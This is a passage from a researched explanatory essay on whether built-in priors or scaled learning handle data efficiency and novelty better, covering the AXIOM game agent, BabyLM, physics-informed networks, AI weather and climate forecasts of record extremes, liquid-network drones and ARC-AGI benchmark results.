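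1. It finds the objects. A set of "slots" competes to explain the pixels, with each slot predicting a patch of a certain colour, size and position. If no slot explains a pixel well, AXIOM adds one. It usually settles on the right number of objects within a few dozen frames.
2. It sorts the objects into types by colour and shape. Every bomb then counts as the same kind of thing, so what AXIOM learns from one applies to the next.
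3. It learns patterns of motion, such as falling or sliding left. Each is a linear formula that turns an object's current state into its next one. All the objects share one library of patterns, and AXIOM adds to the library when nothing in it fits.
4. It learns to predict interactions. For each moving object, it notes the position, speed and type, the nearest object and its distance, the player's last action, and the reward. It groups similar cases into clusters, and each cluster predicts a reward and the next pattern of motion.

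A single event can create a cluster, which is one reason AXIOM learns quickly. But a bomb caught on the left of the screen and another caught on the right may produce two clusters when one would be enough. To form general rules from single events, AXIOM tries merging pairs of clusters every 500 frames and keeps each merger that does not worsen a score balancing the model's accuracy against its complexity.

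To choose a move, AXIOM simulates 512 sequences of 32 actions, scores each by its expected reward and information, and takes the first action of the best one. The designers gave information a weight of 0.1 relative to reward, whereas Cooper and Velasquez derived a weight of 1 from active inference.

AXIOM contains no neural network. It updates its model one frame at a time and, unlike most deep reinforcement learning systems, does not store old frames for further training.

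### Ten games in 10,000 steps

The designers tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games they created with help from a large language model. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn a game, which VERSES says is equivalent to about 12 minutes of human play. Agents gained one point for each success and lost one for each failure.

They compared AXIOM with two deep-learning systems known for learning from little data. BBF learns which actions lead to reward without predicting what will happen next, while DreamerV3 learns a world model and uses it to plan. The table gives each agent's total reward over the 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs.

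| Game | Player's task | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | Fly a bird between pipes | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | Hit a ball past an opponent | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | Cross a busy road | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | Avoid other cars | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | Catch falling bombs | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | Catch fruit, avoid rocks | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | Collect coins, avoid dogs | 190 | −26 | −21 |
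| Hunt | Collect items, avoid obstacles | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | Break bricks with a ball | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | Jump over obstacles | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM won easily in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. Its leads over DreamerV3 in Bounce and Impact were small compared with the variation between runs. AXIOM had the lowest average in Cross and Drive, and its deficits against DreamerV3 in Cross and BBF in Drive are too large to be due to chance. The table therefore does not support the claim in *AXIOM* that its results were higher than or on par with both rivals in every game.

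These totals include the early mistakes, so they measure how fast an agent learns as well as how good it becomes. The designers gave the other two systems 100,000 steps in Hunt and Gold to see whether they would catch up. In Hunt, BBF eventually matched the score AXIOM had reached in a tenth as many steps, while DreamerV3 made no measurable progress. Both systems improved in Gold but levelled off below AXIOM's score.

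"Mastered" is too strong for some of the games. Each crash in Aviate subtracts one point, so a total of −90 means at least 90 crashes, or about one every 110 steps.

AXIOM's model was also small, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters depending on the game, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating it took 18 milliseconds per step, against 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. But AXIOM then spent another 252 to 534 milliseconds planning, which BBF does not do. So AXIOM needed less data than BBF in several games partly because it computed more before each move.

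### Which parts of AXIOM helped

The designers also removed or changed individual parts of AXIOM. These four games show the main effects:

| Game | Standard AXIOM | Without merging | Without the information bonus | With a preset interaction distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | 8 | 34 |
| Cross | −68 | −34 | −7 | −18 |
| Gold | 190 | 45 | 207 | 189 |
| Hunt | 206 | 48 | 216 | 231 |

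Merging mattered most in Gold and Hunt, where the player can move freely around the screen. Without it, AXIOM had to learn separately in each part of the field that a coin is worth collecting. Merging saves data in the same way as the formula, where the designer could ignore position because only the type of object mattered.

The information bonus contributed much less. AXIOM had a higher average without it in eight of the ten games, though many of the differences were small. Collisions are informative at first, so the bonus encouraged the agent to collide more often. The designers expect it to be more useful in games where rewards are hard to find.

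The results on Cross show that scores can be misleading. The version without the bonus scored best of any agent, −7, because it stopped trying to cross the road after a few collisions. The bonus kept standard AXIOM trying, but merging had combined safe upward moves into a single familiar event, so hitting an unfamiliar car seemed more informative than reaching the far side. Without merging, each new position on the road counted as something to learn about, which encouraged the agent to move up.

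The last column shows AXIOM's scores when the designers set the distance at which two objects count as interacting, instead of letting AXIOM learn how distance matters. This raised the average score in nine of the ten games and put AXIOM ahead of both rivals in all ten. But they had to tune the distance for particular games, so by Chollet's standard the extra points reflect the designers' knowledge rather than a better ability to learn.

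None of these tests separates the effect of AXIOM's assumptions from that of its learning method. BBF and DreamerV3 had to discover objects from pixels, whereas AXIOM was built on the assumption that objects exist and designed to look for them. A comparison with a neural network that received a list of the objects and their positions would show how much of the advantage came from the assumption alone. AXIOM's designers discuss several existing object-based neural networks but did not include any in the comparison.

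### Changing the colours and shapes

Halfway through AXIOM's learning, the designers changed either the colours of everything on the screen or the shapes of the objects. New shapes caused little trouble because AXIOM matched them to object types it had already learned. New colours often lowered its score for a while because it treated the recoloured objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved.

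The other two systems did at least as well. Both withstood the change of shape, and BBF also seemed unaffected by the change of colour. The designers suggest that BBF had learned so little by then that its performance could not fall much.

Because AXIOM's structure is readable, the researchers could set it to ignore colour when identifying objects. This removed the performance drop in games such as Explode, but not in Fruits or Hunt, where useful and harmful objects can have the same shape. A comparable repair would be much harder in a network whose weights do not correspond to named properties.

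### How well the games fit the assumptions

In all ten games, objects are plain, single-coloured shapes that move in roughly straight segments. They affect each other only at close range, with at most one interaction per frame, and any reward arrives immediately. AXIOM has almost exactly these assumptions built in. VERSES acknowledges in its article on *AXIOM* that the agent's success "stems precisely from this alignment".

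The results therefore show that a correct prior can save a lot of data. They are weaker evidence on whether one set of assumptions would suit many kinds of task, although the designers used the same settings for all ten games in the main test. VERSES said it avoided the usual Atari games partly because they contain irregularities, such as a penalty that arrives long after the player misses a bomb. Delayed consequences are common outside games, so an agent that cannot handle them would have limited use.

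The company planned to let AXIOM break complex objects into parts, such as a car's wheels and windows, and discover its own assumptions from a range of tasks. It also proposed replacing the strict assumptions with softer preferences. By the calculation at the start of this section, a soft prior can require very little extra data, although searching a much larger set of possible models may take far more computation.

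In a second test, reported in *Verses’ AXIOM*, Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal (2025) ran AXIOM and DreamerV3 ten times each on every game and got scores similar to the original ones. Soothsayer Analytics issued the report as an "independent validation", but Agrawal was a research assistant at VERSES, which also published the report on its website. The test is useful evidence that the original results were repeatable, but it used the same games and left out BBF.

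DreamerV3 had higher averages in Cross, Drive and Impact in these runs. Its best attempt at Cross finished eight points up, so it had learned to cross the road at least sometimes. The report gives DreamerV3's advantage in Drive and Impact as within 1%, but the report's figures for Impact are 204 and 188, a difference of about 9%.

Deshpande and colleagues also counted how many steps each system took to reach a target reward, which is a less reliable measure. DreamerV3's final total in Gold averaged −18, yet three of its ten runs reached the target after an average of 27 steps, apparently because they collected a few coins by luck at the start.

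### Deep networks that learn from little play

Neural networks without AXIOM's assumptions can also learn from much less play than the network in the Frostbite example. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Weirui Ye and colleagues, 2021) describes EfficientZero, a system that played 26 Atari games for 100,000 steps each, or about two hours. Its median score was slightly above a human tester's, and its average was nearly twice the tester's because it did extremely well in a few games. It used about one five-hundredth as many frames as the Frostbite network.

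EfficientZero has no built-in concept of an object. It learns a world model and uses it to search through possible moves before acting. During training, it also predicts the representation of the next frame, much as a JEPA does. Better training signals and more computation can therefore replace some of the data a network would otherwise need.

The result only partly answers Lake and his colleagues. EfficientZero's score in Frostbite was still less than a tenth of the human tester's. It also had ten times as many steps per game as AXIOM, but it played games that had richer graphics and that its designers had not created. Since the two systems played different games, their scores do not show which learns faster. Running both on Atari with the same number of steps would be a better comparison.

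### What became of VERSES

VERSES left AI research before completing its planned programme. In January 2026, it cut about half its staff, according to its *VERSES® Restructures to Focus on Core Target Market* (2026). Its founders, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, resigned in February for what VERSES AI (2026) called personal reasons.

In April, VERSES AI announced in *Prodigii Licenses VERSES® Technology* (2026) that a customer would pay $350,000 for its main product and access to AXIOM, followed by at least $125,000 every quarter. But on 18 June, VERSES AI (2026) said it would stop all AI research and development and end that agreement. Karl Friston, its chief scientist and the originator of active inference, had resigned. Two other executives left after disputes with the board over issues including unpaid wages. In July, VERSES AI (2026) reported that the interim chief executive and the finance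 chief had also resigned by the end of June.

VERSES's reasons for stopping were its limited capital, conditions in the financial markets, the state of its products, and the time it would take to earn revenue. The last two are some evidence that the research was difficult to turn into something customers would buy, but they do not show whether the cause was active inference, the company's particular products or its management. The closure does not change AXIOM's scores, and other researchers can test them because the company had published the code for both the agent and the games.

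Investors' decisions are also poor evidence that an approach works. The money AMI Labs raised shows only that investors had confidence in LeCun's approach. The more serious consequence for active inference is that one of its main sponsors is no longer paying for the larger experiments that might settle the question.

### Children and language models

Children are the usual evidence that learning can require far less data. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, whereas Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers compete to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The training text includes transcribed speech to children, film subtitles and simple articles.

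On the challenge's tests, the best entries in the first year outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. They improved mainly by changing the network and its training, without built-in rules of grammar. Many teams tried presenting easier material first, but this rarely helped much. So ordinary language models use more text than they need to learn at least some grammar, although the small models learned far less about the world than a teenager knows.

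The comparison with children is still uneven, because a network can go through the same text many times. In the challenge's second year, the organisers found that entries trained with more computation generally did better. That year also had a category for models that learned from images as well as text, but no entry in it beat the organisers' baseline models, which suggests that adding images does not automatically reduce the data needed.

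In *Grounded Language Acquisition through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong, Wentao Wang, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake ran a more direct test, using recordings of one child's experience. The boy wore a head-mounted camera for short periods between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers took 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of recordings, about 1% of his waking life. They trained a neural network to represent frames and words similarly when they occurred together and differently when they were mismatched.

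The researchers tested the network by giving it a word such as "ball" and four images from the boy's recordings. It chose the right image about 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Its accuracy fell to about 35% on photographs of unfamiliar objects against plain backgrounds. The network had no built-in knowledge of objects or of how words refer to them, so some early word learning does not require the start-up knowledge that Lake recommended in 2017.

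The test covered only a small part of what a two-year-old knows, mostly names for things the boy could see. The network also benefited from his behaviour without having to produce it. He turned towards things that interested him, picked them up and brought them close to the camera, and his parents talked about what he was doing. A stationary camera in the same house might have produced much less useful training data.

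Supporters of scaling can also object to any comparison with children. A newborn's brain is the result of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which they can regard as earlier training. On that view, a child resembles a pre-trained model learning a new task, and it is unfair to compare the words a person encounters in a lifetime with a model's entire training set.

However, evolution cannot have supplied the equivalent of a finished network. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most 750 megabytes. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, nearly 200 times as much. Evolution can pass on a brain's general layout, its ways of learning and some specific expectations, but not detailed settings for every connection, so its contribution looks more like a prior than a set of trained weights.

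That prior could still be very valuable, since a little correct information can rule out a vast number of possibilities. Its contents are harder to establish. AXIOM supports its assumptions with studies of infants who seem to understand objects and causes, but the infants in two of those studies were 6 and 12 months old. A six-month-old has been awake for well over a thousand hours, long enough to have learned a good deal about objects by watching and touching them.

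## Whether built-in laws hold up better in unfamiliar conditions

Correct built-in assumptions reduce the amount of data a system needs to work in the conditions it was trained on. Supporters of first-principles AI expect these assumptions to help in unfamiliar conditions too. The example of a falling ball shows why they might help and how they can fail.

### A falling ball

Suppose someone drops a ball from a very tall tower and records how far it falls in the first two seconds. Without air resistance, the ball falls ½gt² metres, where t is the time in seconds and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. After two seconds it has fallen 19.6 metres and is moving at 19.6 metres per second. After four seconds it has fallen 78.5 metres. A neural network could fit the first two seconds perfectly and then continue in a straight line at the last slope, which would give only 58.9 metres at four seconds.

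One common kind of network behaves this way. Its units, called ReLUs, output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged, so the network's output is made of straight pieces joined at bends. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that outside the training data such a network soon becomes a straight line in any direction, and so gets most curved relationships wrong. A designer can avoid this problem by building the curve into the input. If the network receives t² instead of t, the distance is a straight-line function of its input, so it can learn the slope from the data and predict 78.5 metres.

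Air resistance makes the law of free fall wrong too. Take a ball that cannot fall faster than 20 metres per second, which is roughly true of a basketball, and let the drag grow with the square of its speed. The predictions for four seconds are then:

| Method | Without air | With air |
|---|---|---|
| Law of free fall | 78.5 m | 78.5 m |
| Network that continues its last slope | 58.9 m | 47.2 m |
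| Law of free fall, plus a learned correction to the distance | 78.5 m | 66.9 m |
| Gravity, plus a learned drag force | 78.5 m | 52.7 m |
| Actual distance | 78.5 m | 52.5 m |

With air resistance, the law misses by 26 metres and the network by 5. The best method keeps gravity and has a network learn how drag depends on speed. This network also continues in a straight line beyond its data, but it doesn't have to extrapolate far, because speed rises only from 15.1 to 19.2 metres per second while the time doubles from two seconds to four. Learning a correction to the final distance works much worse, because that correction has to extrapolate over all the extra time. A hybrid of law and learning can therefore beat both, but only if the designer chooses the right quantity for the network to learn.

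### Networks with physics in their structure

The network in the first section that could not predict a change in a pendulum's energy has a real counterpart. In *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019), Sam Greydanus, Misko Dzamba and Jason Yosinski had a network output a single number, H, which plays the part of energy. A program then works out the motion from the slopes of H:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

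Here q is position and p is momentum. Motion that follows these equations cannot change H, because the contributions from q and p cancel. In simulations of springs, pendulums and orbiting bodies, the energy in an ordinary network's predictions drifted over time, while the Hamiltonian network kept it nearly constant. The Hamiltonian network also did well on recordings of a real pendulum, although that pendulum had a little friction, which the equations leave out.

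A network that conserves energy can still predict wrongly, because the H it has learned may be wrong outside its training data. For the falling ball without air, the true H contains the term p²/2 for each kilogram. If the network's H instead continues in a straight line above the highest momentum in its data, ∂H/∂p stays at 19.6 and the prediction for four seconds is again 58.9 metres, even though the network conserves its own H perfectly.

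Symmetries are safer to build in because they are rarely slightly wrong. When a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Simon Batzner, Albert Musaelian and colleagues built this rule into NequIP, a network that predicts those forces, in *E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials* (2022). Trained on 133 arrangements of atoms in water and ice, NequIP was about as accurate as an earlier network trained on about a thousand times as many. Needing fewer examples matters because each one requires a quantum-mechanical calculation that takes a lot of computing time.

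The rule covers rotated molecules, but not the unfamiliar arrangements that atoms move into at higher temperatures. Musaelian, Batzner and colleagues later trained NequIP on a flexible, drug-like molecule at 300 kelvin and tested it at higher temperatures. At 1,200 kelvin, its errors in predicting forces were about seven times as large as at 300.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had a built-in symmetry: it treated a molecule identically whichever way it faced. AlphaFold 3, which also predicts the shapes of other molecules, drops this symmetry from the part that places the atoms. That part starts from a random cloud of atoms and removes the noise in steps, and it learns about orientation by training on randomly rotated copies. In *Accurate Structure Prediction of Biomolecular Interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Josh Abramson, Jonas Adler and colleagues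 (2024) found that they did not need to build the symmetry in and that leaving it out made the program simpler.

Rotated copies are trivial to make, so data can easily replace this prior. Other physical rules are harder to teach by example. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and on one benchmark AlphaFold 3 got the handedness wrong 4.4% of the time, even though its input specified the correct form. Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and similar programs on proteins whose binding sites they had altered so that a small molecule should no longer fit or stick. The programs often put the molecule in the same place anyway, apparently because they had learned where such molecules usually go without fully learning what holds them there.

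### Forecasting weather that breaks records

Weather forecasting is the fullest test of the two approaches because physics-based and learned models forecast the same days, and their forecasts can be checked against the actual weather. Learned models quickly caught up on average scores. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* reports that Pangu-Weather, which Huawei researchers trained on 39 years of global data, gave better single forecasts than ECMWF's physics-based system when scored against archived weather.

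Average forecast scores mostly reflect ordinary days. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of weather beyond anything in the local archive. The researchers found the hottest, coldest and windiest values for each month from 1979 to 2017 in every land grid cell outside Antarctica, then selected every case in 2020 that went beyond those values. This gave them 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave could produce records in many neighbouring cells.

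Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over the whole year, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most forecast ranges, and all three learned models predicted wind better. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every range, and the gap was widest in short-range forecasts. The learned models also predicted too few records, and they fell further short as the margin over the old record grew. Their errors rose almost in proportion to that margin, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the local record. The same pattern appeared in 2018. The researchers concluded that the learned models had a structural problem with extrapolation, whereas the laws of physics have no such cap.

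That conclusion has since come under strong criticism, because the three learned models were trained to minimise their average error and so tend to predict the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES computes one possible outcome. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a city will reach 42°C, a record, and a 90% chance that it will reach 36°C. The average is 36.6°C, which is 5.4 degrees too low if the record comes. If the possible record is 44°C instead, the average is 36.8°C, which is 7.2 degrees too low. Even a perfect forecast of the average therefore misses by more when the record is higher. In the first example, a forecaster who always predicted 42°C would have no error on the record days but would be 6 degrees too high on all the others.

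Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the comparison on cases in which the forecast, not the observed weather, went beyond the record, and HRES still did better. But Zhongwei Zhang, the lead researcher, is also one of four statisticians behind *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, which found that the ranking depends heavily on the method of scoring. For heat records in 2022, forecasts one to ten days ahead had these results:

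| Model | Records it missed | Share of its record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES came first on a score that counted only the days when records fell. At longer ranges, it came last on a score that also counted false alarms, which can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. The researchers then measured how much information the forecasts contained separately from how well their values matched what happened. All four models had roughly the same information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather slightly behind. A city could reasonably prefer HRES if it fears missing a heatwave, or Aurora if it wants fewer unnecessary warnings.

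### Forecasts that give probabilities

Newer learned models avoid much of this difficulty by producing an ensemble, a set of possible outcomes. ECMWF has long done the same by running its physics model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ECMWF's ensemble with those of two learned models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on heat over land in 2022. It used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the physics ensemble and WeatherGen 21% better.

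Between 39% and 45% of the heat records, depending on the forecast range, were hotter than all 50 of the physics model's forecasts, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. A standard statistical correction, fitted to the physics model's past errors, cut its figure to between 9% and 16%. Many of its misses therefore came from regular biases that a little data could fix. The corrected ensemble still did worse than the learned ones on the Brier score.

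The result also depends on the reference data. The main comparison used ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather, which WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen had also trained on. When Wessel and colleagues scored the same forecasts against the ERA5 archive, the results were mixed and the physics ensemble won some comparisons. The two sources often differed on which cases were records. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models did better again, but by a smaller margin. About half of the station records were above every learned forecast, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble.

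Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble on values further beyond the archive. They measured how far each new record exceeded the old one in units of s, the usual year-to-year variation in that month's extreme. A value 2s above the old record breaks it by a very large margin. Two days ahead, the learned models' scores for heat were 18% to 34% better than the physics ensemble's at the old record and 55% to 62% better at 2s beyond it.

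The learned models' larger advantage at two units comes mostly from raising fewer false alarms, so it doesn't prove that they extrapolate. The physics ensemble gave heat that extreme about eight times the probability its frequency justified. Only 28 cases of heat went that far, and some may have belonged to the same event. On those cases, WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the physics ensemble. The results for cold were more encouraging, because all four learned models did better than the physics ensemble on the deep records that occurred. The results for wind were mixed, and the smallest model was worse than the physics ensemble throughout.

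These tests show that learned models can forecast weather beyond the local record, but they provide less evidence of how the models would handle weather that is new everywhere. As Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, a temperature that is unprecedented in one place may resemble conditions the model has seen in another. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines this possibility using the extreme rain in Dubai in 2024, which had no local precedent. GraphCast forecast it well, perhaps because it had learned from similar storms in other regions. Learned models also do well on some dangerous weather that recurs around the world. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, calls Google DeepMind's model the one to beat for forecasting hurricanes.

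Physics still helps keep a forecast consistent. In a comparison of storms that struck Britain in February 2020, *Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather predicted surface winds at least as well as the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. But their errors in physically linked quantities were less closely related than the physics model's. Without equations that tie a storm's pressure to its winds, a learned model can get one right and the other wrong.

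### A climate with no precedent

A much warmer ocean is a harder test, because no region can provide examples of a whole planet in that condition. In an international comparison, the AI Model Intercomparison Project, learned models of the atmosphere simulate the weather with every part of the ocean surface 2 or 4 degrees warmer. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), which sets out the rules, warns that models trained only on past weather may show large errors or become unstable. Nobody can observe the right answer, so the organisers compare the results with those of physics-based models, which assumes that the physics-based models are roughly right.

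Learned models have responded to unfamiliar conditions in very different and mostly unreliable ways, according to *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate. Gavin's example is persistence. In the training data, tomorrow's weather is usually much like today's, and a model learns to rely on this. If a researcher suddenly warms the simulated ocean, the model tends to keep the air as it was, while a physics-based model would warm it. Some learned models that do well in familiar conditions also stop conserving energy when researchers change those conditions.

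Carbon dioxide offers an even easier shortcut. Its concentration has risen steadily along with temperature, so a model can predict warming by using it almost as a stand-in for the date. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) found signs of this in versions of the learned model ACE2, which seemed to rely more on the rise in carbon dioxide than on sea temperature. In a physics-based model, a warmer ocean heats the air above it even if carbon dioxide stays at its pre-industrial level. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) explains that the comparison project leaves carbon dioxide out of the learned models' inputs because of concerns about overfitting.

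NeuralGCM (NGCM in the first section) combines equations with learning, like the method in the falling-ball example that kept gravity and learned the drag. Its neural network learned the small-scale processes from the difference between the equations' output and the ERA5 archive. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* (2025) notes that the network trained on forecasts of six hours to five days, and that NeuralGCM has no input for greenhouse gases. The researchers also had to hold the average surface pressure fixed to keep long simulations stable.

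*Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) describes earlier tests in which NeuralGCM gave plausible results with the ocean 1 or 2 degrees warmer, but departed from physics-based models' predictions at 4 degrees. The equations of motion hold at all these temperatures, so the learned part is the more likely source of the discrepancy, though why the model succeeds or fails remains largely unexplored. The processes that NeuralGCM learned may have to be extrapolated much further when the whole ocean warms by 4 degrees than drag was in the falling-ball example, where the speed rose only from 15 to 19 metres per second.

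Hybrids are also awkward to build. Gavin thinks they have progressed more slowly than expected, partly because older climate models are written in Fortran while machine-learning components are written in Python. Learned components also fail or produce nonsense more often than the approximate formulas they replace.

Purely learned models can work under milder changes. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test* (2026) tested learned ocean models on the climate of about 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit distributed sunlight differently across the seasons. The models reproduced changes in the timing and size of the seasonal temperature cycle. But average conditions differed only modestly from those in the training data, and the researchers expect future warming to differ much more.

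Better training might reduce the problem without adding equations to the network. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* reports that hiding some inputs during training and removing global averages together improved results on unfamiliar climate data. At a workshop that Gavin attended, other researchers suggested training on ocean temperatures that vary almost at random, so that the network can't rely on temperatures persisting. Such data doesn't exist in nature, so a physics-based model would have to generate it. The laws would then reach the network through its training examples, much as AlphaFold 3 learned about orientation from the rotated copies.

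### Liquid networks and drones

Some engineers offer liquid neural networks as evidence that the right structure can handle unfamiliar conditions without much data. Each unit in such a network follows an equation inspired by nerve cells:

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)] × x + f(x, I) × A

Here x is the unit's state, I its input, τ a time constant, f a learned function and A a learned constant. Because f multiplies x, the input changes how quickly the unit responds. The equation builds in an assumption about how to process signals over time, but no law of flight.

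In *Robust Flight Navigation Out of Distribution with Liquid Neural Networks* (2023), Makram Chahine, Ramin Hasani and colleagues recorded a human pilot flying a drone towards a target outdoors. They trained several networks, including liquid ones, to imitate the pilot from camera images, then had the networks fly the drone in surroundings they had not seen, including other seasons and built-up areas. The liquid networks kept finding the target after large changes of scenery, and the researchers reported that none of the other networks was as robust.

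The other networks included an LSTM, an older design with a memory, and other designs based on differential equations. None was a large vision model already trained on millions of varied images, which a supporter of scaling would use. The task was also narrow, since flying towards one visible object is far simpler than the housework that robot companies try in unfamiliar homes. The liquid networks also learned by imitation, so the experiment compares designs for learning from data rather than theory against data.

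The same laboratory, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has since flown liquid networks that it trained in realistic simulated scenes. This supports the original result but is not an independent replication, and several of the inventors have founded a company, Liquid AI, to develop the technology. In *Flex* (2024), Chahine and other members of the laboratory handled unfamiliar scenes differently, by giving a small flight controller the features that a large pre-trained vision-language model extracts from an image. Much of the robustness therefore came from the larger model's broad training data.

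### Learning the rules of a new puzzle

The ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of Chollet's work on measuring intelligence, are meant to reward learning instead of stored knowledge. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, numbers and symmetry.

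In 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less Is More* described the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters, one ten-thousandth as many as Chinchilla. It drafts an answer, updates a set of working notes several times, uses the notes to revise the answer, and repeats the cycle. She reported that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 37% and 4.9% for Google's large language model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

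The small model could only solve this type of puzzle, and its training gave it an advantage. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it on puzzles of the same type, adding rotated, reflected and recoloured copies, and on the worked examples from the test puzzles. The result shows that a good procedure can make up for a large difference in size, but large models have since overtaken the small one. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

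ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. Nobody states the rules or the goal, so a player has to explore. People can solve every game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring at the release, which compared the number of actions an AI system used on each level with the number used by the second-best of ten first-time human players:

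score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A system that takes 20 actions on a level where the person took 10 scores 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Under that formula, a total of 62.7% could come from finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human player, or from matching the player on some levels and failing others.

The best result at the release was at first 0.37%, which ARC Prize revised in April to 0.50%. Scores then rose very quickly:

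| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Each score depends partly on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The harness behind GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so during a long game the model had little memory of why it had made its earlier moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run that kept this reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the score rose to 38.3%. Chollet accepted such settings provided they are general, open to all users and not made for the test.

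GPT-6 Astra gained in the same way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, at a cost of about $26,000. On a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. Since the model was the same, most of the points it missed on the standard harness were due to how it had to retain information, not an inability to work out new rules.

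In a test that ARC Prize ran with Duke University, knowledge that people had built into a harness for one game didn't help with an unfamiliar game. With the hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on the familiar game and 0% on the unfamiliar one.

### Whether scaled systems can handle novelty

Astra's result makes the general claim that scaled systems cannot handle anything new untenable. The model played games without being given the rules, and on 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median person tested. Larger pre-training runs do not fully explain this result, but Astra's developers did not derive the model from a theory of intelligence or give it a body.

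The games may still have been more familiar to the developers than to the models. Chollet's stricter test, from the first section, requires situations that the developer could not foresee. The format of ARC-AGI-3 was public by the time Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5, so the company could have trained the model on similar games without seeing the hidden ones. Results from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, suggest that something like this may have happened. Claude Opus 5 improved much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on similar material, though his test cannot show what Anthropic used. The test also provides no evidence about Astra, which came later.

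According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote down the rules of each game as compact logical statements and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan its moves. Supporters of built-in knowledge were right that explicit rules help a system deal with something new, but Astra wrote those rules itself after encountering each game, so its designers did not have to know them in advance.

A system that can test its ideas in a new situation needs less built-in knowledge than one that has to predict the situation in advance. Turn-based games suit this kind of testing because their rules are exact, a player can stop to think, and a wrong guess usually wastes only a few moves. The climate models had to predict conditions on a warmer planet from past data alone, without experiments.

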